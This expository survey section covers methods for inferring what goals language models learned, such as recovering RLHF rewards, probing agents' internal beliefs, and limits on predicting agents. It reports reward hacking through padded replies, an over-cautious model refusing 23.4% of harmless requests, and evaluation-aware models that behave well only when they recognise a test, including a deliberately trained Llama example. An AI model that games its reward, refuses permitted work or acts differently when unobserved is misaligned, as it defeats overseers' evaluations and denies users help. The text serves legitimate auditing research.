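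### Recovering the reward behind a change in behaviour

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The language model may learn to reward hack, which means raising its score without writing better replies, for example by padding them. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover the reward without the reward model, using only replies from the language model before and after RLHF.

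They assume a form of the Boltzmann model. With $x$ for the prompt, $\pi_0$ for the baseline, $\pi_E$ for the trained model and $\beta$ absorbed into the reward,

$$\pi_E(\tau \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)\, e^{R(x,\tau)}}{Z(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R(x,\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_E(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_0(\tau \mid x)} + \log Z(x)$$

Suppose the baseline apologises in 20% of its replies to a prompt and the trained model in 60%. Apart from the constant $\log Z(x)$, the reward is $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for replies with an apology and $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$ for replies without one, so an apology adds about 1.79 to the reward.

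Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which sums over all possible replies. Beigi and colleagues avoid it by turning the problem into a guessing game. For each prompt they mix one reply from the trained model with four from the baseline, and train a separate neural network to pick out the first. The probability that it picks reply $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R(x,\tau_i)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R(x,\tau_j)}}$$

$Z(x)$ is the same for all five replies, so it cancels. The network can therefore learn the reward up to a constant for each prompt, which does not affect comparisons between replies to that prompt.

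To check the result, they trained Llama-2-7B, an openly available model, with five known reward models and compared each with its reconstruction.

| Known reward model | Rank correlation | Agreement on which of two replies is better | Overlap between their top 10% of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
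| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The correlation of 0.89 reported in the abstract is the best of the five. The overlap among the highest-scoring replies matters because training pushes a model towards those replies.

Beigi and colleagues also trained the baseline again, using the recovered reward. A GPT-4 judge preferred the new model's replies to those of the original trained model in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference. Measured by the true reward, the new model achieved about 94% of the original's improvement, compared with 68% for a model that imitated the original's replies. This is good evidence that the recovered reward is accurate for the kinds of replies the two models write. However, the retraining used the original method, which penalises straying far from the baseline, so the new model had little chance to find unusual replies that the recovered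 reward overrates.

The formula itself provides no evidence of a goal. Any two models have a log ratio, so the formula assigns a reward to any change between them, including one caused by a bug, just as the logarithm of a policy, used as a reward, reproduces any behaviour. The known reward models make the reconstruction credible. The comparison also misses whatever the baseline already did. If both versions apologised in 60% of replies, the recovered reward for apologies would be zero.

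The next stage is to detect reward hacking. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder on the last hidden layer of the reward network. The autoencoder re-expresses the layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, so the reward becomes a sum of contributions from features that people can often interpret. The researchers feed in replies already known to exploit the reward, and flag features whose average contribution on those replies is more than two standard deviations above normal. For a model that padded its replies, the method flagged 22 features, covering long-winded elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and list-like padding.

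The flagged features' total score ranks a hacked reply above a normal one 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the kind of hacking. For padding, it does so 88% of the time, compared with 79% for a simple rule based on length. The abstract claims over 90% precision in identifying hacking features, but none of the reported results matches that figure. When Beigi and colleagues retrained an over-cautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, and it still refused 91.2% of harmful ones.

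This stage needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking in question, so it cannot find kinds of hacking that nobody has recognised. The features belong to the learner's reward network, so they describe the inferred goal and are not evidence of how the language model decides what to write.

### A belief over objectives

Each of the five reconstructions is a single estimate, so it doesn't show how many other rewards would also have fitted. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead infer a probability distribution over rewards. They trained small language models to avoid toxic language, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and paired each trained model's continuation of a prompt with the baseline's. The inferred reward is a weighted sum of fixed features $\phi$, taken from the language model's numerical representation of a text. The likelihood treats each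 pair as a Boltzmann choice of the trained model's text over the baseline's. The method starts with a broad distribution over the weights and updates it over five rounds of data. On the toxicity task, the average inferred reward picked out the trained model's text in 75% of pairs for a model with 1 billion parameters and 77% for one with 8 billion. On a second task, helpfulness, the figure was about 73%. The baselines wrote toxic text for only about 12% to 26% of high-risk prompts, so many pairs contain two harmless texts, which makes the toxicity figures better than they look.

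Bou and colleagues measure the remaining ambiguity by the volume of the belief. Five rounds left a far smaller volume than one round, although accuracy was nearly the same (75% and 76%). They interpret this as progress against ambiguity, but the measure is unreliable when features occur together, which is when it is most needed, because their method treats the weights as independent to keep the calculation manageable. Suppose two features, such as mud and shade, always occur together, and each weight starts with a variance of 1. If the data fix the sum of the two weights to within about 0.1, the exact belief still gives each weight a variance of 0.50. The independent approximation gives each a variance of 0.01, so both weights appear to be known when only their sum is.

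The uncertainty checks separate two reasons for doubt about a text: the text may be borderline under every plausible reward, or the plausible rewards may disagree about it. Disagreement is the useful warning. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the variance of the score across plausible rewards distinguished affected outputs from normal ones 86% to 88% of the time, while the toxicity classifier did little better than chance. The variance also rose almost perfectly in step with a text's distance from the training data (a correlation of 0.989). Much of that follows from the method, because if each weight has an independent variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the score for a text $o$ is

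$$\mathrm{Var}[R(o)] = \sum_i \sigma_i^2\, \phi_i(o)^2$$

which grows as the features move away from their average of zero. The check therefore detects unfamiliar text, but a wrong weight on a familiar feature can go unnoticed.

The most convincing check is to retrain a model with the inferred reward. Bou and colleagues retrained the baseline with the average reward after each round. With the reward from the first round, the new model learned to avoid toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as under the true classifier. This difference was hard to predict from accuracy on pairs, as it was with Tien and colleagues' robots. The successful rounds show that the reward was usable for one simple objective and continuations of about 20 tokens.

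### Behaviour beside internal representations

A language model may also make a poor choice because it misreads its situation, and neither method tests for that. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examine a model's choices and the internal activity behind them. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, text maps of mazes and asked it to walk to a goal square one move at a time. Its moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest mazes and 79% of the time on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model was not just following a habit such as preferring to go right.

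A useless key did influence the model's moves. In mazes with a key but no door to unlock, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In another maze, two routes were equally short but one passed a useless key, and the model collected the key in 67% of runs. A reward for reaching the goal quickly would be the same for both routes, so the preference suggests that this reward doesn't fully explain the model's choices. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. We would also need to know how often the model takes the same route when the key is absent before attributing the whole preference to the key.

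They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to reconstruct the model's picture of the maze. The probes identified the contents of about 70% of squares and usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many apparent failures to pursue the goal may therefore come from false beliefs about the maze, like the robot's false belief that it would sink in mud.

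The 58% figure needs a benchmark, as do the results of revealed-preference tests. Because one or two of the four moves are usually optimal, even a randomly wrong map would make roughly a quarter to a half of the mistakes look optimal. Over all moves, the real maze also explained the model's choices slightly better (87%) than the reconstructed one (83%).

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to the same model in a maze with a key and a locked door. They defined the value of each state, $g(s)$, as a weighted sum of features from the model's internal activity, and assumed a Boltzmann choice between the states that the four moves lead to. The inferred values predicted 29.2% of unseen moves when the model had to answer immediately and 45.2% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing. The method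 recovered much more structure from the moves of an optimal planner, so a weak method does not fully explain the low figures.

Okcu and colleagues also measured regret by the model's own apparent beliefs. With $\hat q$ for the probability that probes assign to each state, $a$ for the chosen move and $T(s,a)$ for the state it leads to, they define the belief–action gap as

$$\max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

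Reasoning reduced the gap from 0.467 to 0.268, even though the probes located the agent less accurately afterwards. The model therefore acted more consistently with its apparent beliefs, but those beliefs did not become more precise. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. A learner that saw only the moves might wrongly infer that the model had a false belief about the wall or an odd liking for it.

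Information that a probe can read may play little part in a model's decision. Okcu and colleagues could predict how decided the model was from its internal activity, but editing that activity to push the model towards a particular move produced the move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random push of the same size. Adding one sentence to the model's written reasoning in favour of its second choice changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases even when the model had been at least 95% sure of the move it went on to make. These results cover only the edits they tried, but they show why reading a goal inside a model is weaker evidence than changing it and observing the predicted change in behaviour.

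### Known goals and unknown predictions

Even a learner that knows a model's goal exactly may be unable to predict its choices in new conditions, because those choices also depend on what the model believes its actions will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much remains open. They assume that:

- the agent has an internal model of cause and effect, and chooses whatever it expects to have the highest utility
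- in the observed environment, its beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct, which they call grounding
- the observer can see the situations, decisions and utilities, with enough variety to estimate the effects of every decision

Suppose the new environment fixes some variable at a value $z$. In the simplest case, utility $Y$ is 0 or 1 and the agent has no other information about the case. With $P_d$ for the probabilities under decision $d$, the observer can rule out a decision $d^*$ exactly when some other decision $d$ satisfies

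$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) > 1$$

Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. In the records, 40% of patients have well-controlled blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The hospital now gives everyone a second drug that controls blood pressure, but the records don't show how the other 60% of patients would respond to either treatment with their blood pressure controlled. If treatment 1 would work for all of them and treatment 0 for none, treatment 1's overall success rate would be 0.8 higher than treatment 0's. If the reverse is true, it would be 0.4 lower. The AI might believe either, because both match the records. Here the sum in the condition is $0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6$, so the observer cannot rule out that the AI will choose treatment 0. With the same success rates, the observer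 could rule this out if more than two-thirds of patients had controlled blood pressure to begin with.

Bellot and colleagues prove that no decision can be ruled out if the observer knows only that something about a variable will change, not how. Weaker assumptions also widen the range. If the AI's beliefs may differ from the observed probabilities by up to 0.1, the lower limit falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the measured one. If its measure of health is good at least 90% of the time when the recorded measure is good, the limit is −0.64. If nothing connects the two measures, the limit is −1, and the observer can learn nothing about the choice from the AI's behaviour.

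These worst-case limits allow for a belief that few doctors would take seriously, that treatment 1 works for every patient seen with controlled blood pressure and for nobody else. An observer who assumes that similar patients respond similarly can predict more, and Bellot and colleagues show that assumptions about causal structure can narrow the range.

### When the model can recognise a test

All these methods also assume that the model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026) drops that assumption in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* and calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any information correlated with being tested. A model can be evaluation-aware without being deceptive, for example if it has come to rely on the format of test questions.

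His theorem assumes that the tester observes a finite set of interactions, that the possible models include some whose behaviour depends on signs of a test, and that two of the possible models behave identically in every tested interaction but differently in others. It follows that no test of this kind can distinguish those two models. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the third assumption. That assumption would hold equally for models that cannot recognise tests, since finite testing always leaves some inputs untried.

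Evaluation awareness undermines random sampling, the usual remedy for the limits of finite testing. If a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random from real use and finds no violations, the violation rate in real use is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. That inference fails if the model can tell that the prompts are a test, because it may behave differently in real use.

But a model that relies on imperfect signs will sometimes mistake a test for real use. If it misbehaves whenever it sees no sign of a test, and misses the signs in 1% of tests, then 300 tests have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. To match a well-behaved model exactly, as the third premise requires, it must behave well whenever there is any chance of a test. Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ. With $Z$ for everything the model observes, $\mathbf{R}$ for whether it is in a test or in real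 use (each equally likely), and $I$ for the information that one gives about the other, measured with natural logarithms,

$$V \le \sqrt{2\, I(Z; \mathbf{R})}$$

where $V$ is the largest possible difference in the probability of any behaviour. If a single cue identifies tests correctly 60% of the time, the rate of a behaviour can differ by at most about 20 percentage points between tests and real use. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is 86 points. Making tests resemble real use therefore has a measurable benefit, although $Z$ includes the requests themselves, so ordinary differences in subject matter also raise the limit.

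Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to follow the rules when a prompt explicitly marked a test. The model behaved differently when prompts conveyed the same intent only implicitly. This shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce evaluation-dependent behaviour, but not how often such behaviour arises without being trained in. Measuring that requires one experiment on how accurately a model distinguishes tests from real use, and another on whether its behaviour changes when signs of a test are added or removed. The first experiment is not enough alone, because a model may be able to recognise a test without acting on it.

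### Better alternatives or evidence from inside

Better alternatives can correct several of these faults. If the baseline shares a habit with the trained model, the learner can add replies from an older version or an unrelated model without that habit. If padding and quality rise together, the learner can compare replies of equal length. The medical AI becomes predictable once someone observes its choices, and their results, for patients who take the second drug. Bellot and colleagues prove that even partial experiments, which fix only some of the variables that will change, can narrow the range.

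Testers can vary known signs of a test in the same way. Santos-Grueiro describes an agent that crosses a lava field safely when most of the route has guardrails and takes a dangerous shortcut otherwise. Most of the route has guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but a single layout without them would reveal the shortcut. However, the tester would first have to suspect that the guardrails matter, and a language model could respond to a cue in its prompts that no person has noticed.

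Evidence from inside the model could help here. If a probe detected that a model represents its situation as a test, the tester would know that the model's good behaviour may not carry over to real use. Only internal evidence could show what a model believes about conditions nobody can safely create, or whether it regards its own decisions as fair. Bellot and colleagues prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with an agent that believes a person's group makes no difference to the outcome and with one that believes it makes a large difference.

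The internal evidence needs its own counterfactual test before it is useful for prediction. If a probe finds a representation that the model is being tested, the researcher can suppress it, give the model the same prompts and see whether its behaviour changes. A change in the predicted direction would be evidence that the model uses the representation. No change would be harder to interpret, because Arghal and colleagues found that editing every layer at once changed their model's moves but editing a single layer did not.
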